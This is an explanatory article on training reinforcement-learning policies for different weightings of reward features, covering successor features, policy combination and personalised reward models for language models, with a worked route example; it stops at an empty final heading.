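# Training policies on different weightings of reward features and combining their outputs

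## Rewards as weighted sums, and the problem of changing weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward. In most practical problems, the reward has to reflect several goals. For example, a delivery vehicle should be both fast and safe. Designers often measure each quantity separately and add up the measurements with weights, so a person who cares more about safety gives it a larger weight. Training then produces behaviour that suits those weights. Someone with different weights needs different behaviour, and the obvious way to get it is to train again from scratch.

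An alternative that takes less computation is to train a few policies on different sets of weights and combine their outputs when given a new set. Researchers have proposed quite a few ways to do this for simulated agents, robots and language models. Some of these methods come with proofs, while others do well in experiments but fail on problems small enough to work through by hand.

### Agents, policies and values

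The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. An agent (the program that acts) takes an action in its current state, receives a reward, moves to a new state and repeats the cycle. Chance may affect which state comes next, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The designer decides what counts as an action. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of driving, where an action can be turning the wheel, making a right turn, or driving to a given location.

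A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, including states the agent would never reach by following the policy. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along the way is the return. When a problem has no natural end, or when early rewards are worth more than late ones, researchers discount rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after a delay of two steps counts as 8.1.

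The action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following a given policy from then on. If an agent knows the action values of its current policy and switches, in every state, to the action with the highest one, then by Bellman's policy improvement theorem the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Most training methods that estimate values work by repeating this step.

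### Rewards as weighted sums

A reward feature, written φ, is one measurable quantity that enters the reward, such as distance covered or energy used. Put several of them in a list, put the weights in another list w, multiply the matching entries and add:

reward = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

In principle, any reward can be written in this form, because the reward itself can be one of the features, as Barreto and colleagues point out. But if the features stay fixed and only the weights vary, the possible rewards are limited to weighted sums of those features. Each w then defines a new task in the same environment. Barreto and colleagues give the examples of an animal that values water and food differently as its thirst and hunger change, and a producer that makes the same goods while market prices change. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making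 in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the same form to trucks, with weights on safety, time efficiency and energy efficiency.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the dot product of the weights w and the policy's feature totals, which are the expected sums of each feature over an episode. For example, a policy that collects on average 6 units of speed and 3 of safety has an expected return of 6w₁ + 3w₂. Successor features are the same kind of totals for single actions. The totals depend on the policy and the environment but not on w, so an old policy can be evaluated under new weights without measuring it again. However, this only evaluates policies that have already been trained and doesn't produce new ones.

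By convention the weights are positive and sum to 1, as in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). Scaling the weights to sum to 1 doesn't change how a plain weighted sum ranks policies, just as doubling every weight would double every policy's score and keep their order the same.

### The route example

A vehicle has to cross a town. The reward has two features, speed and safety, and is not discounted. At the start the vehicle can take action a or action b, each of which leads straight to the destination, or action c, which leads to a junction with three roads to the destination. The totals for each complete route are as follows.

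| Route | Speed | Safety | Score at w = (1, 0) | Score at w = (0, 1) | Score at w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c, then the fast road | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| c, then the careful road | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| c, then the middle road | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Policy A is trained on w = (1, 0), where only speed counts. It takes a at the start, and would take the fast road if placed at the junction. Its action values at the start, under its own weighting, are therefore 10 for a, 0 for b and 8 for c. Policy B is trained on w = (0, 1). It takes b at the start, and would take the careful road at the junction.

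For a user with the weighting (0.5, 0.5), the best route goes through the junction and down the middle road, for a score of 7. Policies A and B each score 5. Neither goes to the junction, and neither would take the middle road if it were at the junction, so a good combination rule would have to select an action at both steps that neither policy would choose.

In a variant of the problem, the middle road does not exist. The best achievable score at (0.5, 0.5) is then 5, which A and B both reach already, while going to the junction leaves the vehicle with 4. A rule that always heads for c therefore does well in the first version but does worse than A and B in the second.

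### The Pareto front

Some routes can be ranked without weights. Route a beats the fast road from the junction because it is better on speed and no worse on safety. Hayes and colleagues call this relation Pareto dominance and define it as being at least equal on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so no feature can go up without another going down. In the route example, it consists of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). Route a, route b and the middle road do not dominate one another, so choosing among them takes a judgement about how much each feature matters.

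Weights are one way to express that judgement, but they have known limitations. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that linear weights cannot enforce a strict priority of one objective over another, or select outcomes in the non-convex parts of the front, roughly where it curves inwards. The route example shows the second limitation if the middle road scores (4, 4) instead of (7, 7). Nothing in the table dominates (4, 4), so it is on the front. But its weighted score is always 4, while the better of a and b always scores at least 5, so no weighting selects it. A person who insists on at least some of each feature has a sensible preference that the weighted sum cannot represent. Researchers still use linear weights, largely because they are simple to optimise and easy to read.

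### How language models fit in

A language model is also a policy, and its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) treat the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state. Each action appends one token, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete. The transitions are deterministic, since appending a given token to a text always gives the same longer text.

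The reward itself usually has to come from people, because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model. (In current practice this is one stage among several, next to training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions.) The human data consist mostly of comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y) and that

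probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-reward option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

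A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the annotators, and a language model that chases its score without restraint gets worse, a problem known as over-optimisation. The standard remedy is to keep the trained model near its starting point, the reference policy. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of its probability for the response divided by the reference policy's probability. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part ways. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, implementers fold the penalty into the reward and subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward model's score.

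With several reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, the reward becomes w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and the reward models serve as the features. Unlike in the plain case, the overall size of the weights now matters, because doubling all of them has the same effect as halving β, which lets the model drift further from the reference policy.

### Why retraining does not scale

The simplest way to handle changing weights is to train a separate model for each weighting. Lee and colleagues measured the GPU time this takes for a fairly small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the two rewards. Training on eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, took 101.94 GPU hours, while training just two models, one per reward, took 18.53. Each run took a little over nine GPU hours in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from doing fewer runs and would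 grow with every further weighting. Each run also produces a separate copy of the model to store and serve.

Even eleven points may be too few. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) argues that covering the space of preferences requires a fine mesh, because a slight change in the weights can greatly change the best solution. The route example has two such jumps. In one, the best route changes from a, with totals (10, 0), to the middle road, with totals (7, 7), when the speed weight drops from 0.71 to 0.69. A coarse grid can easily miss where the switch happens.

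The problem gets much worse as features are added. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) considers the simplest case, where each preference is a two-way choice: answers for a schoolchild or for an expert, brief or thorough, friendly or unfriendly. Three such choices make eight combinations and six single preferences, so training a policy for each preference instead of each combination saves little. But each added choice doubles the number of combinations and adds only two single preferences, so ten choices make 1,024 combinations and 20 single preferences.

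For weights that vary continuously, the size of the grid depends on its layout. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) give one feature the top weight of 1, let every other feature take any of k levels between 0 and 1, repeat this with each feature in the top position, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. For d features this gives kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ distinct points. Their grid for four rewards had 14,911 points, which corresponds to 16 levels. With 16 levels, two rewards would need 31 points, three would need 721, and five would need 289,201. Their actual grids for two and three rewards were coarser, with between 13 and 61 points. Fine-tuning a language model 14,911 times is impractical, and Kim and colleagues built their method to avoid doing so.

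In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that there are often fewer than five objectives in practice, but the number of preferences over them is unbounded because people differ. Hayes and colleagues stress that people also change their minds. Users often cannot name the right weights before seeing the results, and doubling the weight on a power plant's output, for example, may not double the output. Engineers usually guess the weights, train, look at the behaviour and guess again. In each round, they make trade-offs that should be left to the people who have to live with the outcome.

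Not every weighting needs its own policy. In the route example, three policies are enough: a is best when the speed weight is above 0.7, b when it is below 0.3, and the middle road in between. Kim and colleagues start from the same observation, that a policy optimised for one weighting can be close to the best for many others. The hard case is when no stored policy suits the weighting, as with A and B at (0.5, 0.5), and a suitable one has to be produced without another training run.

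### Places to combine policies

Stored policies can be combined in four ways. The first is to choose one policy at the start of an episode, either by its score or by a weighted random draw, and follow it to the end. The second uses action values. At every step, the agent compares how much reward each stored policy would get from each available action under the new weights. The third merges the policies' probability distributions over the next action, which for language models is the next token. Shi and colleagues do this with models that share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The fourth combines the policies' parameters, the numbers inside their neural networks. Rame and colleagues average these in proportion to the reward weights. The resulting network takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals, but the method requires that they all started from the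 same pre-trained model.

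## Where the reward features come from

Every way of combining policies needs a list of reward features. A designer can write the list, a program can infer it from the rewards of earlier tasks, or a model can learn it from people's choices between pairs of outputs.

### Features fixed by the designer

A designer who knows what the reward depends on can make each of those quantities a feature. In 2016, Barreto and colleagues did this for a simulated world of four rooms, where an agent picks up objects on its way to a goal. The objects belong to three classes, and the reward for each class changes from task to task. Each class has a yes-or-no feature for touching one of its objects, and a fourth yes-or-no feature is for reaching the goal. The weights are the current task's rewards for these events.

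In the same paper, a simulated robotic arm must move its tip to one of 12 targets. Each of the 12 features measures how close the tip is to one target, and each task gives a weight of 1 to its own target's feature and 0 to the others. The agent trained on only four targets, but it also improved at reaching the other eight.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are designer's features too, since developers choose them in advance. Hand-picked features have names that people understand, so a user can set the weights directly. But no weighting can express a preference about something missing from the list. Unnecessary features do less damage. When Barreto and colleagues added six irrelevant classes of objects to the four rooms, and random noise to the features, performance fell gradually.

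### Features learned from several tasks

Sometimes a designer can observe the rewards of several tasks without knowing what produces them. The problem is then to find a small set of signals from which all those rewards can be rebuilt. Barreto and colleagues tried this in the four rooms. An ordinary agent, which learned each task from scratch, first worked through 20 tasks and recorded what it did and what it earned. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the rewards. It has one hidden layer, which all the tasks share, and 20 outputs, one per task. For a step from state s to state s′ in task t, training minimises

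(φ(s, s′)·wₜ − r)²,

where φ(s, s′) is the activity of the hidden layer, wₜ holds the weights leading to output t, and r is the reward that the agent received. Because all 20 predictions have to go through the same hidden layer, training favours signals that are useful across tasks. Most steps earn nothing, so the researchers threw away three quarters of the zero-reward steps to balance the data.

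Barreto and colleagues compared agents over a sequence of 250 tasks. The agents with successor features, whether learned or designed, earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that reuses old policies. Agents with learned features even reached good performance sooner than the agent with the designer's exact features. The researchers suggest this is because the learned features are active almost everywhere and so give the agent something to learn from at every step, while the designed ones are zero except at objects and the goal. However, the test was favourable to learning features because the network's input included a record of which objects the agent had picked up, and the exact features follow directly from that record.

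### Rewards used as features

This procedure learns the features first and the reusable policies afterwards, so it wastes the policies from the first 20 tasks. But successor features are predictions of future feature totals, so learning both at once makes the predictions outdated whenever the features change. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) found in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that this made training unstable, so they dropped the hidden features and used the rewards of the training tasks as the features.

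A small example shows why this loses nothing. Suppose that two training tasks have the rewards

r₁ = 0.8 × speed + 0.2 × safety
r₂ = 0.2 × speed + 0.8 × safety.

Someone who sees only r₁ and r₂ can still express an equal weighting of speed and safety as 0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂, and speed alone as (4/3)r₁ − (1/3)r₂. In general, the training rewards are r = Wφ, where each row of the matrix W holds the weights of one task. If there are as many linearly independent tasks as features (meaning that no task's weights are a weighted sum of the others'), one can solve for φ, so every weighted sum of the hidden features is also a weighted sum of the training rewards. Using the training rewards as features also makes each successor feature an ordinary action value, which standard methods can learn. It is the value of one stored policy under the reward of one training task.

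New tasks may have rewards that no weighted sum of the training rewards can match. Barreto and colleagues proved a guarantee for this case. The agent takes some reward rᵢ that the features can express as a stand-in for the true reward r, and in each state picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy. Its action values then fall short of the optimal ones by at most

2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε).

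Here ‖·‖ is the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term is the error of the stand-in, the second is the distance from the stand-in to the nearest reward rⱼ used to train a stored policy, and ε is the error in the estimated action values. The bound on the loss therefore grows smoothly as the new reward moves away from what the features can express. But the multiplier is 20 when γ = 0.9, so a stand-in that is off by 0.1 in a single state can add 2 to the bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect a total discounted reward above 10, so the guarantee is informative only when the approximations are good.

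In their experiment, the loss from missing features was milder than this worst case. The agent moved through a three-dimensional room, which it saw only through a first-person camera, and collected objects of four types. The researchers deliberately chose a defective set of training tasks, with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The last is the sum of the first two. The third and fourth object types earn the same reward in every task, so no combination of these tasks can value them differently. On new tasks that did value them differently, the agent did worse in some cases, but in general the effect was not strong.

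Reward features can express a task's reward even when none of the trained policies performs well on that task. Barreto and colleagues give the example of flipping the sign of every training reward, so that all objects become harmful. The flipped rewards can express the same tasks as before, but standing still is now optimal in every training task, so the resulting policies are useless when a new task rewards collecting objects. Similarly, in the route example, speed and safety are enough to express every weighting, but neither policy A nor policy B takes the middle road. Barreto and colleagues left open how to choose training tasks whose policies cover the behaviour that new tasks need.

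### Features learned from human comparisons

For text, the reward has to come from people's judgements, and people disagree about what they like. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue for a reward that depends on the user. They give an example in which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A single reward model that always favours the majority leaves 49% of users dissatisfied every time. If the system instead picks each answer as often as people prefer it, everyone is dissatisfied about half the time.

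Their reward-feature model gives each user h a personal weight vector w_h and defines the user's reward for response y to prompt x as

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y).

The features φ are the d outputs of a large neural network that all users share. The training data are the usual comparisons between two responses, with one addition, an anonymous number that identifies the rater. When rater h prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻, the loss for that comparison is

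−log σ(w_h·[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but each rater has a separate reward. Suppose there are two features, and one response scores 0.5 higher than the other on the first and 0.2 higher on the second. For a rater with weights (2, −1), the reward difference is 0.8, which gives a 69% probability of preferring that response. For a rater with weights (−1, 2), the difference is −0.1 and the probability is about 48%. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Nobody has to name the features or explain a choice. Unlike in the usual convention, the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

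A new user ranks a few pairs of responses. The system then freezes φ and fits only the new w, using the same loss. With φ fixed, this is logistic regression, which has no poor local optima where the fitting could get stuck. It also has very few unknowns, for example 32 weights instead of the network's two billion parameters.

### Why more comparisons cannot replace more raters

Good features have to suit people who took no part in the training. Barreto and colleagues studied how far a model's loss on the training comparisons can differ from its loss over the whole population. Suppose that m raters, drawn at random, each judge n pairs, and that the loss for a comparison lies between 0 and 1. For any one model, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

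(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

A is the variance of the loss across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. More comparisons per rater reduce A/n but not B, because they give no information about people who were never asked. More raters shrink the whole expression towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

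For illustration, take A = B = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.077 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.028 |

A thousand comparisons from a thousand people give a much better guarantee than an unlimited number from a hundred. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater. This is awkward in practice because training also has to estimate each rater's weight vector, and one comparison cannot determine several weights.

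A second bound, for the model that training selects, has an extra term that grows slowly with the variety of models that training could have selected. Personal weights increase this variety and therefore the amount of data needed, so they help only when people's tastes differ.

### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues built their model on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, and trained it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with alternative responses (60,829 training examples). They simulated the raters to control how much raters disagreed. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of vowels or adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes each property, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters, and always prefers the response with the higher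 total score. The researchers did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the choices of, usually, 60 raters. They then tested it on 500 new raters.

After ten ranked pairs from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices. An ordinary reward model, which treats all users alike, predicted 62.6%. Refitting only the last layer of the ordinary model for each user gave 62.9%, so almost all of the gain came from distinguishing between raters while learning the features. The 32-feature model's accuracy rose to 76.6% with 30 pairs and 79.0% with 90. With only five pairs it was 58.9%, so personalising too early can give worse predictions than the ordinary model.

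The researchers also put ten of a user's rankings into the prompts of two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the user's next choice. Both performed at about chance, probably because they fell back on their own idea of a good answer, while the user's rankings depended on features such as vowels and adverbs. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, the models predicted 62% to 64% of choices correctly, but Gemini did just as well without the ten examples. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about what current models can do with the same information.

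A harder test replaced users with published reward models, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, another dataset. Each model in turn stood in for the new user, while the others served as raters. Each was trained on real people's judgements but reflects an average over many people, so the models tend to agree. Even after the researchers removed the examples with the least disagreement, the gains were weaker and less consistent than before, although the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individual people but did not test this. Their theory also implies that having only seven or nine raters puts their method at a disadvantage.

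### Reward factorisation and LoRe

Two other teams arrived at nearly the same model at the same time. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) concentrated on how to train it and how to question a new user. The loss depends on the product of two unknowns, the features and the weights, so a bad starting point can lead to a poor solution. To choose a starting point, they arranged the data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table by a few underlying patterns, and started from those patterns. They also penalized large weights. Without either measure, results varied much more from one training run to the next.

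After each answer, the method also selects the next question to ask the user, which is about the pair of responses whose predicted ranking is most uncertain given the data on the user so far. In tests, 15 questions selected this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The researchers estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is direct evidence that a short questionnaire can capture something about a person's taste, but the sample is small, and the volunteers never compared the method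 with simpler kinds of personalisation. The researchers made that comparison only with language models as judges. Responses based on users' own written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while responses from reward factorisation beat them 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user.

The method needs data in which several people judge the same pair of responses, and most public datasets don't have that. PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, had no such overlap, so the researchers used language models to simulate the users and supply the missing judgements.

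Also in 2025, Bose and colleagues proposed LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling. According to Barreto and colleagues, it differs from their own model mainly in requiring each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Most rules for combining policies use weights like these, but they are slightly less expressive because a user who dislikes a feature cannot give it a negative weight.

### Learning weights from clips of behaviour

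People who train robots or game-playing agents often compare short clips of behaviour, and most methods assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider the situation at the start and end of a clip. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but stops before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Total reward favours the first clip because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

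Knox and colleagues therefore score a clip by its regret, which is the sum of the regrets of its steps. A step's regret is the best return available from the state minus the best return still available after the action, so a step that keeps the best outcome within reach has zero regret. The probability of preferring a clip depends on the difference in regret, through the same formula σ as before.

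The best available return depends on the reward weights, which the method is trying to learn, so a direct approach would have to solve the whole decision problem again after every small adjustment to the weights. Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features. They take a set of policies trained on random rewards and store the successor features ψ of each. For any candidate weights w, the value of each policy is ψ·w, and they estimate the best available return with a smoothed maximum of these values. The estimate is too low wherever no stored policy is close to optimal.

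They tested the idea with 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a small grid with features such as road surface, coins and roadblocks. Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). It also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, though both methods always did so when there were many. The participants had learned the van's rewards beforehand, and the researchers excluded those who misunderstood the task, so people who are less sure of what counts as good driving may choose differently.

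The two methods give identical predictions if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. For language models, the difference between the methods matters when people judge unfinished work.

### What learned features mean, and how many to use

Learned features don't come with names, unlike those a designer defines. To interpret the features they had learned, Shenfeld and colleagues took the responses that scored highest and lowest on each one and asked GPT-4 to describe the difference. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits the researchers had used to create the simulated users. This was an easy case, however, because they had built the data from seven clearly named traits.

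Learned features are also hard to interpret because different sets of features can fit the same choices equally well. A user with weights 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety makes the same choices as a user with weights 0.5 on "speed plus safety" and 0.2 on "speed minus safety". Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any invertible mixing of the features leaves the predictions unchanged if the weights change to match. Their penalty on large weights fixes the scale but still allows rotations. A single learned weight therefore has no fixed meaning, and a user who increases one weight may change several recognisable qualities at once. The mixing also matters for combining policies, since a policy trained on speed alone behaves differently from one trained on speed minus safety.

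The right number of features depends on how many independent ways people differ and how much each user is willing to answer. A model with too few cannot tell some users apart, but Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many can become a separate reward model for each rater and learn little that carries over to new people. Their simulated users differed in 13 independent ways, and models with 32 or more features performed well even when users disagreed most. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six features. The singular values of the training data, which measure how much each underlying pattern contributes, also levelled off at about six, so checking them may be an easy way to choose the number of features before training.

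Training one policy per feature would take six runs in one case and 32 in the other. With six features, the 16-level grid from Kim and colleagues would take 5,386,591 runs. Neither team trained such a set of policies. Instead, Barreto and colleagues used the personal reward to pick the best of up to 40 finished responses, and Shenfeld and colleagues used theirs to select or steer a single model's output.

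## Successor features: valuing one policy under any weighting

Successor features score a stored policy under new weights. They are based on an older idea, a table that predicts which states a policy will visit.

### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. States with similar futures have similar values, so a good description should represent them similarly. Two spots on either side of a wall can be a metre apart and still have very different futures.

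The successor representation is a table M for one fixed policy. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s, where a visit counts for less by a factor of γ for each step of delay. Multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and adding up gives the value of s:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × reward(s′).

For example, suppose a policy walks through three rooms in a row, with γ = 0.9. The first room's entries in M are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the third room holds a reward of 10, the first room's value is 8.1. Moving the reward to the second room raises that value to 9 but doesn't change M.

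The drawback is the table's size. An environment with 10,000 states needs 100 million entries, and a robot that sees through a camera is almost never in exactly the same state twice.

### Deriving Q = ψ·w

Barreto and colleagues made the idea practical in 2016 by predicting reward features instead of visits to states. The derivation starts from the action value of a in state s under a policy π:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

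Each reward is a weighted sum of that step's features, so

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …].

The weights are the same at every step and involve no chance, so they can move outside the sum and the expectation:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w.

The expectation that remains is the successor features ψ(s, a), a list with one entry per feature. Therefore

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

All the information about the environment and the policy is in ψ, and the user's preferences are in w. For a language model rewarded at the end of a response, ψ for a token lists the average score each reward model would give the finished text. The successor representation is the special case with one yes-or-no feature for every possible transition.

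The derivation fails if the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the only feature is room temperature, and one policy keeps the room at 20 degrees while another alternates between 10 and 30. Without discounting, both have the same ψ over an even number of steps, but someone who wants exactly 20 degrees would value them very differently. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) handles such cases by predicting how often each feature value will occur, instead of the total. The agent can then apply any reward function to the feature values, but it has to learn a whole distribution. A designer could also add "closeness to 20 degrees" as a second feature, but would have to think of it before training.

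### Learning ψ from experience

An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate ψ from experience. The total from now on equals the features of this step plus the discounted total from the next step on:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for action values, with features in place of the reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that in principle any reinforcement learning method that estimates values can therefore learn ψ. The usual choice is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction towards a slightly later one. After each step, the agent updates

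ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a)],

where α is the size of the adjustment.

In the route example, suppose that all the speed and safety comes from the last road, that α = 0.5, and that the estimates for policy A start at (0, 0). The vehicle repeatedly takes c and then the fast road. After one trip, the estimate for the fast road is (4, 0), while the estimate for c is still (0, 0). After two trips they are (6, 0) and (2, 0), and after three (7, 0) and (4, 0). Both approach (8, 0), but the estimate for c lags because it is updated from the estimate for the road.

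Policy A never takes c, so these trips have to come from another policy. They can still train policy A's successor features, because the update uses the action policy A would take next, whatever the vehicle actually does. One recorded step can therefore train the successor features of many policies. In their robotic arm experiment, Barreto and colleagues used every step to train all four stored sets.

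The policy is usually still improving while the agent learns ψ, and each change of policy changes the futures that ψ has to predict. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of the field, discusses this problem and the similar one caused by changing features.

### What ψ leaves out

At the start of the route example, policies A and B have the following successor features and resulting scores at w = (0.5, 0.5).

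| Action at the start | ψ under policy A | Score | ψ under policy B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 0) | 5 | (10, 0) | 5 |
| b | (0, 10) | 5 | (0, 10) | 5 |
| c | (8, 0) | 4 | (0, 8) | 4 |

Actions a and b end the trip, so the policy makes no difference to them. After c, policy A takes the fast road and policy B takes the careful road.

These scores are exact, but neither policy takes the middle road, so the table contains no information about that road or its score of 7.

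At the junction, ψ includes the middle road, with totals (7, 7), because taking it ends the trip. A vehicle there could compare the three roads under the new weights and pick the right one. But from the start, the middle road is two choices away. Successor features give the value of one free choice followed by the old policy, so they miss any improvement that requires changing two choices together. Generalised policy improvement, which compares these values across several stored policies, has the same limit.

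### One network for many weightings

Learning a separate ψ for each policy takes a lot of computation when many policies are stored. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) instead train a single network ψ(s, a, z), where the extra input z is the weighting that the policy is optimal for. The score of that policy under the user's weighting w is ψ(s, a, z)·w, so z selects the policy and w determines how much its results are worth.

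During training, the network's prediction for z moves towards the target φ + γψ(s′, a′, z), where a′ is the action that maximizes ψ(s′, a′, z)·z. This target does not depend on the user's weighting w, so any recorded step can train the network for any z, even one that no agent has acted on.

In the route example with z = (0.5, 0.5), the three roads at the junction score 4, 4 and 7, so a′ is the middle road and the prediction for c moves towards (7, 7). Action c then scores 7 at the start, more than a or b. The network has learned the best route from other policies' data, although that data must include at least one trip down the middle road. Unlike scoring A and B, this produces a new policy, but it requires further training on the new weighting.

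Borsa and colleagues tested this on a similar problem. A traveller in a new city can go straight to the best coffee shop or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to look around first and then choose among places that offer some of both. Policies trained on coffee alone and food alone never look around, so choosing actions from their successor features works poorly for most mixed tastes, even when those features are exact. A network trained on random values of z quickly came close to the optimum.

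Their larger experiment, in a three-dimensional room with four types of objects, gave more mixed results. The agent gathered its data on four tasks, each rewarding one type, and trained on values of z close to those four weightings. For new weightings, setting z = w worked less well than using the predictions for the four training weightings. Adding z = w to those four sometimes made performance worse, especially when some objects had negative rewards. The researchers think errors in ψ are a likely cause. When they trained on a wider range of z, setting z = w did almost as well as using the four training weightings. The network can make useful predictions for weightings between those it trained on, but only where training covered that range reasonably well.

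### Successor feature sets

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the successor features of all possible policies together. For each state, it builds the set of feature totals ψ that policies can achieve, including policies that choose at random. The best achievable value under a weighting w is the largest w·ψ in the set, and the ψ that gives this value also determines which action the agent should take first.

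They build the set backwards from the end of the episode. In the route example, the totals available at the junction are (8, 0), (0, 8) and (7, 7), plus all the averages that random choices among them can produce. At the start, actions a and b add (10, 0) and (0, 10), and random choices fill in the shape between all five points. The point (7, 7) is one of its corners, so the weighting (0.5, 0.5) leads to c. The same set can also be used to find a policy with given feature totals, such as those of a human demonstration, or to show that none exists.

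This solves the problem of the missing route, but it requires an accurate model of the environment, and an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep only the furthest points in a limited number of directions. They tried this on an 18 × 18 grid and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with its positions and speeds reduced to a 12 × 12 grid. Some error remained in directions they had not chosen in advance, however long the computation ran. Storing more points reduced this error, while more features or uncertainty about the current state increased it.

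### Forward-backward representations

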